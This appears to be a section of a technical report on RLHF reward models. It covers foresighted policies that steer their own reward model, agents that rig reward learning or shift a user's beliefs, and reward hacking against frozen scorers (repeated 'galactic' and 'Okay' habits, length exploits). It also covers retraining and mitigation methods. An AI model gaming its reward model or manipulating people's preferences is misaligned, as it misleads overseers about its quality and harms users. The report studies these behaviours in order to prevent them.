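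Some of the relaxed form's wins may come from caution, since the judge was instructed to penalize confident falsehoods. The standard model answered 2% when asked what share of the brain people use, while the relaxed model answered that it couldn't provide that information. The relaxed model also declined to identify the United Arab Emirates from a description that the other two models recognized. All three models scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so there was no sign of a general loss of ability.

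Gauthier and colleagues also found that their strong-convexity assumption failed at all 81 points they checked along a run of the 10-dimensional task. The exact and relaxed formulas still gave similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This suggests that replacing the matrix with the identity does little harm in that task. But the exact formula describes a best response only when the assumption holds, so the similarity doesn't show that either direction is the true steering term.

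### Is foresight self-correcting?

Gauthier and colleagues describe the dynamics of a foresighted policy as self-correcting, because the policy is penalized for answers that will lower its later scores. But they also note that an answer earns a bonus if it pushes the reward model toward overrating the policy's outputs. Both effects come from the same term, which measures only whether later scores rise, regardless of whether the rise is justified.

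Foresight corrects the policy completely in one case. Suppose the reward model can add a constant to all its scores and is trained on accurate ratings of the current policy's answers, using squared error and no regularization. At the best fit, changing the constant can't reduce the loss, so the errors average to zero over those answers. The average score after refitting therefore equals the average true value, and a policy that maximizes that score also maximizes true value. This holds even if the reward model is too simple to score individual answers well.

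Comparisons don't provide this guarantee, because the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another. A reward model trained partly on older answers doesn't provide it either, because its errors then average out over a different set of answers.

Without the constant, a foresighted policy can raise its average score without giving better answers. In an invented example, half the prompts are technical questions, where an answer's true value equals its level of detail, from 0 to 1, and half are casual questions, where detail adds nothing. The reward model scores an answer by multiplying its level of detail by a single weight. A myopic policy gives full detail everywhere, so the refitted weight is 0.5 and the average score is 0.50, equal to the average true value. A foresighted policy gives full detail on technical questions but only 0.41 on casual ones. This raises the refitted weight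 to 0.85 and the average score to 0.60, while the average true value stays at 0.50.

Anticipating the retraining cuts pointless detail by more than half, but it also leaves the policy overrated by a fifth. Good technical answers keep the reward model's weight on detail high, which gives the policy unearned points on casual questions.

The relaxed form can't produce this effect directly, because it ignores how training on one answer changes the scores of others. Accurate feedback on a single answer moves its score toward the true value, so the relaxed correction always has the right sign, although too large a coefficient would overcorrect. The risk of bonuses for overrating therefore applies mainly to the exact form, which the experiments did not use to train a policy. A better approximation to the exact form would bring back this risk along with the full benefit.

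### When the learner can influence its teacher

So far the annotators' ratings have been accurate and fixed. If the policy can affect what people say they want, foresight becomes more dangerous.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while maximizing it. In the main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking earns a reward of 10 under the banker's goal, and medicine earns 1 under the doctor's. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. The child asks the mother even if asking her lowers the reward by 1 under either goal, because the remaining 9 is still more than the 1 from asking the father.

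Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function it expects to learn. They proved that the reward functions in any riggable process can be relabeled so that the best policy is certain to give up reward under every function it might learn. The agent may also avoid learning. In their simulation, an agent could ask either parent which career to pursue. When both would have said doctor, it asked neither, stayed undecided and went for the money. It earned 4.9 by its own estimate, which gave the two possible goals equal weight, but −0.1 by the correct goal.

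Being uninfluenceable is a stronger property than being unriggable. It means that the learned reward depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't change. A retrained reward model comes close to this if people's preferences are stable, their ratings are accurate, the data cover all the relevant kinds of answers, and the model can represent those preferences. The steering term vanishes under roughly the same conditions. When they don't hold, the policy's choice of answers affects what the reward model learns, much as the child's choice of parent affects what the child learns.

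As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose that the agent pursue the reward function it would have learned by following some fixed default policy. In RLHF, the nearest equivalent would be to train the reward model only on a reference policy's answers. The trained policy could then no longer steer the reward model, but the reward model would also learn nothing from the trained policy's new answers, which are the reason for retraining it.

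People's preferences can change as well. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points on the first attempt because Bob objects, then earns 100 on each later attempt because he now approves. If Bob's opinion at each moment sets the reward, influencing him is the best strategy whenever the system plans more than two steps ahead.

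A myopic system would leave Bob alone, but Carroll and colleagues call a short planning horizon a useful but imperfect safeguard, since it can create incentives for other kinds of influence. For example, a policy can learn to flatter without planning ahead if annotators reward flattery immediately. Freezing Bob's original preferences is also imperfect, because if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned them, it would work to keep him one.

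### Incentives that myopic training hides

A myopic policy is designed without foresight, but the training process as a whole may still have some. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between an incentive that is present, because some behavior would improve performance, and one that is revealed, because the learning algorithm would actually find that behavior. In ordinary RLHF, the incentive to steer the reward model is present but mostly hidden, and FPO deliberately reveals it.

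In one test, an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that maximizes only its current reward should defect, and simple policy-gradient learners did. The experimenters then trained many such learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Cooperation often emerged, even though each learner's objective still covered only the current round, because learners whose earlier moves had set up good rewards were more likely to be copied.

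The same could happen if a developer runs several RLHF pipelines through repeated retraining and keeps the policy with the highest final score. This would favor policies that had successfully steered their reward models, regardless of the objective used in each update. Choosing by fresh human evaluation would weaken this pressure, as long as the policies had not influenced the evaluators.

Myopia can also fail without selection. Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning, a standard method, kept cooperating in three of five runs even when set to ignore all future reward. It had mostly seen cooperation follow cooperation, so it overestimated the value of cooperating. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could profit from its own earlier actions, reduced such behavior to near the baseline in the simple tests but did not work well in a more complex simulation of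 news recommendation.

*MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, recommends the opposite of FPO. In tasks with several steps, it trains the agent to maximize only the current step's reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much that step improves future prospects. The agent can learn far-sighted behavior, but only if the overseer recognizes it as useful, so it gains nothing from a long-term plan that the overseer doesn't understand.

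For a retrained reward model, this would mean asking a separate evaluator which answers are likely to mislead later training, instead of rewarding the policy for raising its own later scores. The evaluator could still approve a bad answer. *MONA* accepts that risk, arguing that exploits within a single step are easier to address than those spread over many.

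## What happens when the reward model stays frozen?

A policy can't influence a reward model that never changes, so the steering term is zero. But every error in the reward model also remains until training ends, so the policy has plenty of time to find it.

Developers have other reasons to freeze a reward model, such as giving the policy a stationary target. Each change to the reward model changes which policy is best.

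Freezing also makes runs easier to reproduce and compare. Because only differences between scores matter, a score of 2.1 from one reward model may mean the same as 1.8 from another. A frozen model scores every checkpoint on the same scale. A developer can repeat a run with a different learning rate and know that a change in the reward model did not cause any difference in the results.

### The overoptimization curve

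Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can train against a frozen reward model before the policy's answers get worse. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of those labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained GPT-3-style policies against each smaller model, mostly without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold model's scores for the policies' answers.

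The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the initial policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$, and $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from it. A higher $\alpha$ means a larger gain at every distance, and a higher $\beta$ means that the gain runs out sooner. The slope of the curve is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$. Setting it to zero gives the peak:

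$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R(d^*)=\beta d^*$$

With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the gain peaks at 1.79 when $d^*=e^{1.5}\approx4.48$, which is a KL divergence of about 20. The gain falls to zero at a KL divergence of about 148. If $\beta$ were 0.3 instead, the peak would move to a KL divergence of about 106, with a gain of 3.09.

Stopping too late loses more of the gain than stopping too early. A policy that stops at half the peak distance gets 85% of the maximum gain, while one that stops at twice the peak distance keeps only 61%, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

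Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$, so the policy could move further from its starting point before its gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

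For the gold score to fall rather than level off, errors in the reward model's scores must get worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Ackermann and colleagues later developed this argument about distribution shift. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. If each score were instead the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high scores would partly mean choosing lucky noise, but higher scores would still mean better answers on average.

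Gao and colleagues also used the formula to predict the effect of retraining. If a developer splits the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the final gain rises by $\beta d\log k$. In the example above, two stages would raise the gain at $d=4.48$ from 1.79 to 3.04. The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same after each retraining and that the distances of the stages add up to $d$. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of stages.

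These experiments used models from 2022. Their coefficients don't carry over to other models, but the shape of the curve has held up better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### Counseling and creative writing

Overoptimization still happens with much larger models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps against frozen reward models, in one experiment on clinical counseling and another on short stories. The reward models' scores rose throughout, but the policy's score on an outside counseling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. On a writing benchmark, it peaked at 58.9 and ended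 at 54.8.

The policy had learned to begin about 60% of its counseling replies with "Okay", up from almost none, and to use the word "galactic" in nearly all its stories, whatever the prompt.

In a second set of runs, Baldo and colleagues kept the reward models frozen but added penalties. Every five steps, another language model read a sample of the policy's answers and could describe one new bad habit that the reward model seemed to favor. The policy then lost half a point for each of these habits that a judge found in an answer. These runs ended at 3.80 and 60.5, above the best checkpoints of the runs without penalties. The frozen reward models therefore still contained useful information about quality after the original policies had begun to decline.

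### A frozen critic in mathematics

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a frozen scorer that kept working. The scorer is a critic, a network that estimates the probability that an answer will turn out to be correct. Reinforcement learning often uses a critic to reduce noise in the updates and gets the reward from elsewhere, but here the frozen critic supplied the reward as well.

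For the first 800 steps, a program that checks mathematical answers supplied the reward, and the critic learned from about 563,000 checked answers. The experimenters then froze the critic and went back to the policy from step 700, so the critic had already trained on answers from a slightly more advanced policy than the one it would score. The policy had 4 billion parameters and trained without a KL penalty.

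When two answers to the same problem were both right or both wrong, the critic gave the longer one a lower score, a flaw the policy could exploit. Li and colleagues used 512 checked answers to estimate a correction for length and to choose a pass mark. An answer earned 1 if its corrected score exceeded the pass mark and 0 otherwise.

After 300 steps, the policy averaged 41.1% on four tests, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained with the answer checker and 40.0% for the policy that both started from. The critic's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, started at about 0.96 and showed no significant decline over 310 steps.

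This is a fairly mild test of a frozen scorer. Even the answer checker raised the average by only 1.8 points, so the policy had little left to learn and perhaps little pressure to change. A critic can also raise its AUC by recognizing which problems are hard, even if it can't tell good attempts from bad ones at the same problem. The measurements were also noisy. In one of the two runs tested without the answer checker, the estimated change was −0.006 per 100 steps, with a standard error of about 0.008, so the true decline could have been as large as 0.02.

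The pass mark degraded more than the ranking. At the start, the share of answers that earned a reward was at most one percentage point above the share that were correct. By step 300 the gap was about five points, so the policy was earning more rewards for wrong answers.

Li and colleagues also tried using the critic's score directly, without a pass mark. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems. The initial policy scored 21.2% on this set.

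| Reward | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, no length correction | 23.8% | 17.1% | −35% |
| Continuous, weak correction | 24.2% | 22.1% | −4% |
| Continuous, medium correction | 25.4% | 19.6% | +13% |
| Continuous, full correction | 29.2% | 16.2% | +34% |
| Pass mark (mean of three runs) | 25.7% | 21.2% | −2% to −7% |

The run that used the continuous reward with the full correction reached the highest accuracy of any run, including the one trained with the answer checker, which peaked at 25.0%. Its accuracy then fell below its starting level. By step 250 the policy was stating its answer 68 times per response, up from about twice, and rarely finished within the length limit. The critic's AUC fell only from 0.968 to 0.932. A scorer can still rank answers well on average while the policy trained against it gets much worse.

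A pass mark removes much of the incentive to exploit small errors. If changing the length of a correct answer raises its score from 0.7 to 0.9, a continuous reward increases, but a reward with a pass mark of 0.52 stays the same. But the pass mark wasn't enough by itself. In a run with a pass mark but no length correction, answers became 20% shorter within 100 steps, and accuracy fell by 4 points.

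The critic also failed on answers unlike those it was trained on. With a limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), fewer than 1% of answers were complete, and of the answers the critic rated above the pass mark, only 21% were correct. A policy trained under that limit fell from 49.1% to 39.1% when tested with enough tokens to finish its answers. The static reward model in Cooper, a study of updating the policy and the reward model together, also collapsed on mathematical problems, so a mathematical task does not guarantee success.

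Freezing the critic cut each training step from 582 seconds to 421. Over 300 steps this saved 107 GPU-hours, but the earlier training that produced the critic and the starting policy had used about 940.

### Games and simulated robots

Freezing can also protect a reward model from bad data. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, studied four grid games and three simulated robots. Each task had a loophole that gave extra reward without serving the real goal. Their main method predicts how learning from a new experience would change the policy, and rejects the experience if the resulting policy scores lower under the current reward model and value estimates.

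To find out whether this filter was necessary, the experimenters removed it and froze the reward model while the policy kept learning. They had trained the reward model on data without the loophole, either from a safe version of the game or from random movements that were unlikely to trigger it. If they had kept updating the reward model in this experiment, it would have learned to predict the extra reward from the exploit. Retraining on accurate human comparisons doesn't have that problem.

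Policies trained with the frozen reward model matched an "oracle", a policy trained on the true reward, in five of the seven tasks, including all three robot tasks. The robot policies had to progress from random movements to useful ones, so a policy can move far from the training data without making a frozen reward model useless.

In one of the two failures, a shortcut to the goal crossed a forbidden cell. The reward model's training data always included a supervisor who punished the agent for taking the shortcut. In the full game, the supervisor was absent half the time, and the frozen model's predictions became unreliable. Nine of ten runs did worse than the worst oracle run.

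The other failure involved a bucket that makes every tomato in a garden look watered. The policy collected rewards for this illusion and neglected the tomatoes. Opryshko and colleagues caution that the comparison with their full method isn't fair, because that method had access to a model of the garden's true state.

Averages can also hide a failure. On the four-legged robot, the frozen model matched the oracle on average. But in one of ten runs, the policy found errors in the reward model that made its predicted reward far higher than any achievable reward, while its true performance collapsed.

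### What decides how long a frozen scorer lasts

An error in the reward model matters most if it reverses the direction of an update. Many algorithms compare several answers to the same prompt and make those with above-average scores more likely. Suppose four answers have true values of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The third answer is below the average of 2.5, so training should make it less likely. This still happens if the reward model overrates that answer by 0.4, because its score of 2.4 is below the new average of 2.6. But if the reward model overrates it by 1, its score of 3 is above the new average of 2.75, and training makes it more likely.

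In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a method for frozen reward models. For each answer, they calculate how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to move the answer's score to the other side of the average. Answers that would need only a small change get less weight in the policy update. In most comparisons, the resulting policies had the highest win rate according to a gold reward model.

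Training the reward model on more data lets the policy move further safely, but the safe distance grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify raising the KL limit by only about 2.3.

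Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons closely matched the predicted dependence on $M$. But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than selecting answers does, so a limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

A low KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety either, because a small change in the policy can be enough to exploit an error in the reward model. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, a model's accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while its proxy reward rose. Its KL divergence was still below 0.01.

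A coarser reward gives the policy fewer small errors to exploit, but it contains less information. A pass-or-fail reward suits mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. For short stories, it would erase the difference between adequate and excellent work, which a preference reward model is largely meant to capture. A developer who wants to reward that difference needs a finer score, and the policy can then exploit small errors in that score.

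## Does retraining the reward model between policy runs help?

Errors in a frozen reward model last until training ends. Retraining the reward model on comparisons of the policy's newest answers can correct some of these errors before the next run. Most published experiments find that this helps. How much it helps is less clear because the experiments often changed something else along with the reward model.

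### Weekly retraining at Anthropic

Anthropic retrained its reward models about once a week while building an early chat assistant, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers talked to the newest policies and chose between two answers at each turn. The researchers added these comparisons to the older ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, trained new policies against those models, and gave the new policies to the crowdworkers. According to *RLHF Deciphered*, a 2024 survey, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) also used this practice in an earlier summarization project, and *RLHF Workflow* (2024) names Llama 2 as another large project that used it.

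Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models because the models became less reliable at high scores. They had split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of the two. The two models' scores for the policy matched closely for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave the policy higher scores than the other one did. They attributed the unreliability at high scores to a shortage of very good answers in the data, which a better policy could supply.

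Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly process to policies trained on the original data alone. But the weekly process had also used about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. They trained another on the same number of comparisons, drawn equally from early models, models that wrote several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, and policies from the weekly process. They then trained a policy with each reward model, using identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model had learned from the mixed data.

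Each policy in this comparison trained against a single frozen reward model, so the benefit came from better answers in the data. Retraining can produce such answers, but so can picking the best of several, which supplied a third of the data. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the retrained policies contributed.

The newer comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between early models' answers, but only 67% of comparisons between the newest policies' answers. Another concern was that reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, which would make the new data less varied too. Bai and colleagues partly addressed this by having crowdworkers talk to several versions of the policy at once.

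### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

Wolf and colleagues ran the full cycle four times in simulation. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion replaced the annotators. In each round, the gold model compared answers that the latest policy gave to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new reward model on these comparisons and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

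In the first round, which is ordinary RLHF with a frozen reward model, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high KL divergences, as long as each policy run started from the original fine-tuned model. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold model's narrowed with each round. For most methods the gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

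Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round. By the fourth round, the pooled set was four times its original size, and Gao and colleagues had already found that more data reduces overoptimization. But reward models trained on a constant number of comparisons also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, so more data can't explain the whole improvement.

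Pooling may also help by preventing overcorrection. In the variant of the earlier regression example where manipulation has a cost, shortsighted agents add $\theta$ to their feature, and repeated refitting settles at a weight of 0.68. A scorer that refits only to the latest data uses weights of 1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.61 in its first four rounds. The low weight in the second round discourages manipulation, so the next data make the feature look more trustworthy than it is. If the scorer pools equal amounts of data from every round, the weights are 1, 0.67, 0.675 and 0.678. This calculation is this report's own, and Wolf and colleagues don't report such swings in their runs.

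They also tried combining the reward models. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the weights of all the models so far did about as well as using only the latest. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score for each answer did nearly as well as pooling the data.

### What a restart changes

Each new policy run can start from the original fine-tuned model or continue from the previous policy. Wolf and colleagues found restarting to be the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous run overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Restarted policies whose reward models used the same sampling of old and new data improved every round. Starting each run from a weighted average of the previous run's first and last weights produced steady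 improvement, but runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover.

Write $F_N(\theta,\mu)$ for the policy that results from $N$ training steps against reward model $\theta$, starting from policy $\mu$. If $\mu_0$ is the fine-tuned model, the policy after round $k$ is

$$\mu_k=F_N(\theta_k,\mu_0)\ \text{ with restarts,}\qquad \mu_k=F_N(\theta_k,\mu_{k-1})\ \text{ without them.}$$

If each run restarts from the same initial policy, the final policy depends only on the current reward model, apart from random variation in training. This matches the 2021 model of a slow scorer. Without restarts, the final policy also depends on every earlier reward model, and a good reward model can look bad because its run started from a damaged policy.

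A restart doesn't make the reward model a leader, because the developer still fits it to earlier policies' answers. But a restart does let the developer compare several candidate reward models fairly, by training a policy against each from the same starting point.

Restarts also prevent the policy from leading. If the developer discards a policy after collecting its answers, giving up score to influence the refit can benefit only its successor.

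The 2021 theorem for epochs of constant length relies on continuing, but it applies only to agents whose loss has no traps. The policies that failed to recover seem to have been in a trap. Wolf and colleagues attribute the policies' failure to a loss of variety in their answers, which leaves reinforcement learning with few alternatives to select from.

Even with restarts, the rounds aren't guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues note that repeated retraining converges quickly to a performatively stable reward model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. They expect the last condition to fail in general. Their KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.0001. With a coefficient that small, if two answers are equally likely under the fine-tuned model and one scores just 0.001 higher, the optimal policy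 gives the higher-scoring answer 99.995% of the time. A tiny change in the reward model could reverse that preference, although a policy trained for only 6,000 steps won't shift that far.

### Refitting without new labels

Collecting new comparisons takes time and money. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose refitting the reward model to the current policy using only the old comparisons.

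They first show that the usual reward model is inconsistent for later policies, which means that even with unlimited data it won't reach the best fit to those policies' answers. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that wrote the answers in the comparisons and $\pi_i$ a later one. As the number of comparisons grows, the reward model approaches the best fit to $\pi_1$'s answers. If it can't represent people's preferences exactly, the best fit to $\pi_i$'s answers is generally a different model.

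Suppose the true value of an answer of length $x$ is $4x-x^2$, which peaks at a length of 2, and the reward model can only fit a straight line. If the first policy's answers are spread evenly between lengths 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 3, so the reward model favors longer answers. Once the policy's answers are spread evenly between lengths 2 and 3, the best line has a slope of −1, so a reward model retrained on those answers would favor shorter ones. With more ratings of only the original short answers, the slope would stay at 3 and the policy would keep making its answers longer.

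Importance weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to comparisons that resemble the current policy's answers. When the developer refits the reward model, each comparison of answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ has its loss multiplied by

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_2\mid x)}$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the first policy to give one of the answers and twice as likely to give the other, the comparison counts six times. The developer can calculate these probabilities from the two policies, so the refit needs no new answers or labels. With enough data, the refit approaches the scorer's best response to the current policy, written $\theta_{\mathrm{BR}}(\mu)$ earlier.

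Reweighting can require a very large number of comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to the largest weight, and weights grow quickly with answer length. If every token in two 50-token answers has become 20% more likely, the pair's weight is about 80 million. A few comparisons would then determine the whole fit. Reweighting also can't show what people think of a kind of answer that doesn't appear in the data.

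For language models, Ackermann and colleagues therefore weaken the correction. They mix some of the current policy's probability into the denominator and raise the resulting ratio to the power 0.001. By their formula, a comparison that has become a million times less likely under the current policy keeps 98.6% of its weight, and no comparison's weight rises by more than 0.23%. The refitted reward model in these experiments is thus trained on almost the same data, with almost the same weights, as the first one.

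### How much of the gain comes from the refit?

In the main experiments, the policy summarized Reddit posts. A gold reward model labeled the comparisons and judged the final summaries against reference summaries. After each 100,000 training samples, the experimenters refitted the reward model and continued training the existing policy. Over three seeds, the win rate for a policy with 1 billion parameters averaged 62.9% with PPO and a frozen reward model, and 73.6% with two refits. The refits added about 19% to the running time.

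But the method also makes two other changes at each refit. It resets the value network, which estimates expected reward during training, together with the optimizer's stored state. It also moves the KL reference, so that the penalty measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. Ackermann and colleagues tested these changes separately, with a single seed:

| Method | Win rate |
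|---|---|
| PPO with a frozen reward model | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moved KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds (one refit) | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds (two refits) | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference without changing the reward model raised the win rate by 7.9 points, about two thirds of the 12.1 points that the full method gained in three rounds. The remaining 4.2 points are not much more than chance could produce, since the win rates in the three-seed experiment had standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method did.

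It is also unclear whether the remaining gain comes from the importance weights. In another single-seed test, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO, so a stronger correction did not consistently do better. Perhaps any newly trained reward model would help, because it might not repeat the errors the policy learned to exploit in the old one. Refitting with equal weights while keeping the other two changes would test this, but the reported ablations don't include such a run.

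The full method beat PPO on every model and dataset tested. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, three rounds raised the summarization win rate from 47.3% to 75.4%. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both annotator and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. These results are stronger evidence for the whole package of changes than for retraining the reward model.

Ackermann and colleagues got good results by continuing from the previous policy, while Wolf and colleagues found that continuing failed. One likely reason is that PPO's gold score in the summarization experiments had leveled off when the new reward model was introduced, whereas the policies that Wolf and colleagues continued had already overoptimized heavily. Wolf and colleagues recommend stopping each run early if the next one will continue from it.

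### Longer training between refits

Ackermann and colleagues also varied how long the policy trains before each refit. Intervals of 100,000 samples gave a higher gold score than intervals of 50,000 or 25,000, both at the end of training and at the same KL divergence.

Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the value network is the reason frequent refits do harm. After each reset it has to learn the new reward model's scores, and its error was high for roughly the first 20,000 samples. That is a fifth of a 100,000-sample interval but four fifths of a 25,000-sample one. If they are right, the harm from frequent refits depends on the training algorithm. GRPO has no value network to retrain, because it estimates expected reward by averaging the scores of several answers to the same prompt. Ackermann and colleagues used GRPO for their largest policy but did not vary the refit interval for that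 policy.

The test used only one random seed, and the interval also set how often the KL reference changed. Shorter intervals looked better early in training, so they might suit a developer who can run only a few policy updates. Because every refit reused the same comparisons, the test can't measure the value of collecting fresh human feedback more often.

### Using the policy's progress as a label

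In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) retrain the reward model on new answers without new human labels. They assume that the policy gets better with training, so they label the newer policy's answer to each prompt as better than the older policy's.

They divided about 60,000 prompts into three parts. They trained the policy on the first part, then the reward model on answers to the second, then the policy again on the third, so there were two policy updates for each reward-model update. The reward model's training data also included some of its own earlier rankings, to keep it from forgetting what it had learned. Both models had 8 billion parameters. Each policy update used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The reward model ranked these answers.

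On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 judges answers to everyday instructions, the policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. A policy given three DPO updates with a frozen reward model reached 47.2%, even though it trained on all three parts of the data.

Part of this gap appeared before the reward model had changed. After the first policy update, the win rates were already 38.4% and 33.6%. The methods differed at that stage partly because Shi and colleagues saved several versions of the policy during each update and kept the one the reward model rated best. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical questions, the lead was 3.6 points after the first update and 3.7 at the end.

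A better test of the new labels is to retrain the reward model without them. When Shi and colleagues did this, using only the reward model's own earlier rankings, the final policy's win rate fell by 6.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.5 on Arena-Hard. The retrained reward model was also more useful to another policy, Mistral-7B, which reached 46.8% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with it and 42.0% with the original. The retraining had therefore taught the reward model something about good answers in general, beyond the habits of one policy.

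The method relies on newer answers being better. If the policy has overoptimized, its newer answers may be worse, and training on the labels then teaches the reward model to prefer the worse answers. Shi and colleagues discard pairs in which the reward model confidently prefers the older answer. This removes some bad labels, but it can't catch those where the reward model overrates the newer answer. They warn that overoptimization may occur if the rounds continue without limit.

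### When the final run is longer than the earlier ones

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct a human-written reward function over several rounds. In each round they train a policy on the current reward, compare its behavior with that of a fixed reference policy, and refit the correction to all the comparisons so far. Their tasks are simulations of highway traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing, plus a small grid game. The faulty insulin reward, for example, put too much weight on the cost of treatment, so the policy saved money but worsened the patient's health.

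When the correction favors one behavior over another, the method tends to lower the reward for the worse one rather than raise it for the better one. This leaves the original reward in place for behavior that nobody has compared yet, so the policy still has a reason to try it. In most of the tasks, the method with this rule and the comparisons against the reference policy needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

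Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that if the policy doesn't change from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the comparisons are noiseless and cover every possible pair of behaviors from the two policies, and that the corrected reward fits all of the comparisons.

The guarantee doesn't make the policy optimal. In one of their examples, the policy can choose among four states, and an early correction leads it to a state better than the reference policy's. Every later comparison confirms that this state is better, so the reward stays the same and the policy never tries a third state that is even better. As with the loan cut-off of 51, the data collected at the stable point don't show that a better option exists.

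To test whether the corrected rewards would last, the researchers used them to train new policies from scratch. McKinney and colleagues had shown in 2023 that a reward function learned alongside one policy can fail to train another. In the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations, the new policies did nearly as well as possible when they trained for the same number of steps as the policies in the correction rounds. With longer training, they did as well or better in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but in the insulin simulation they got worse after substantially more steps.

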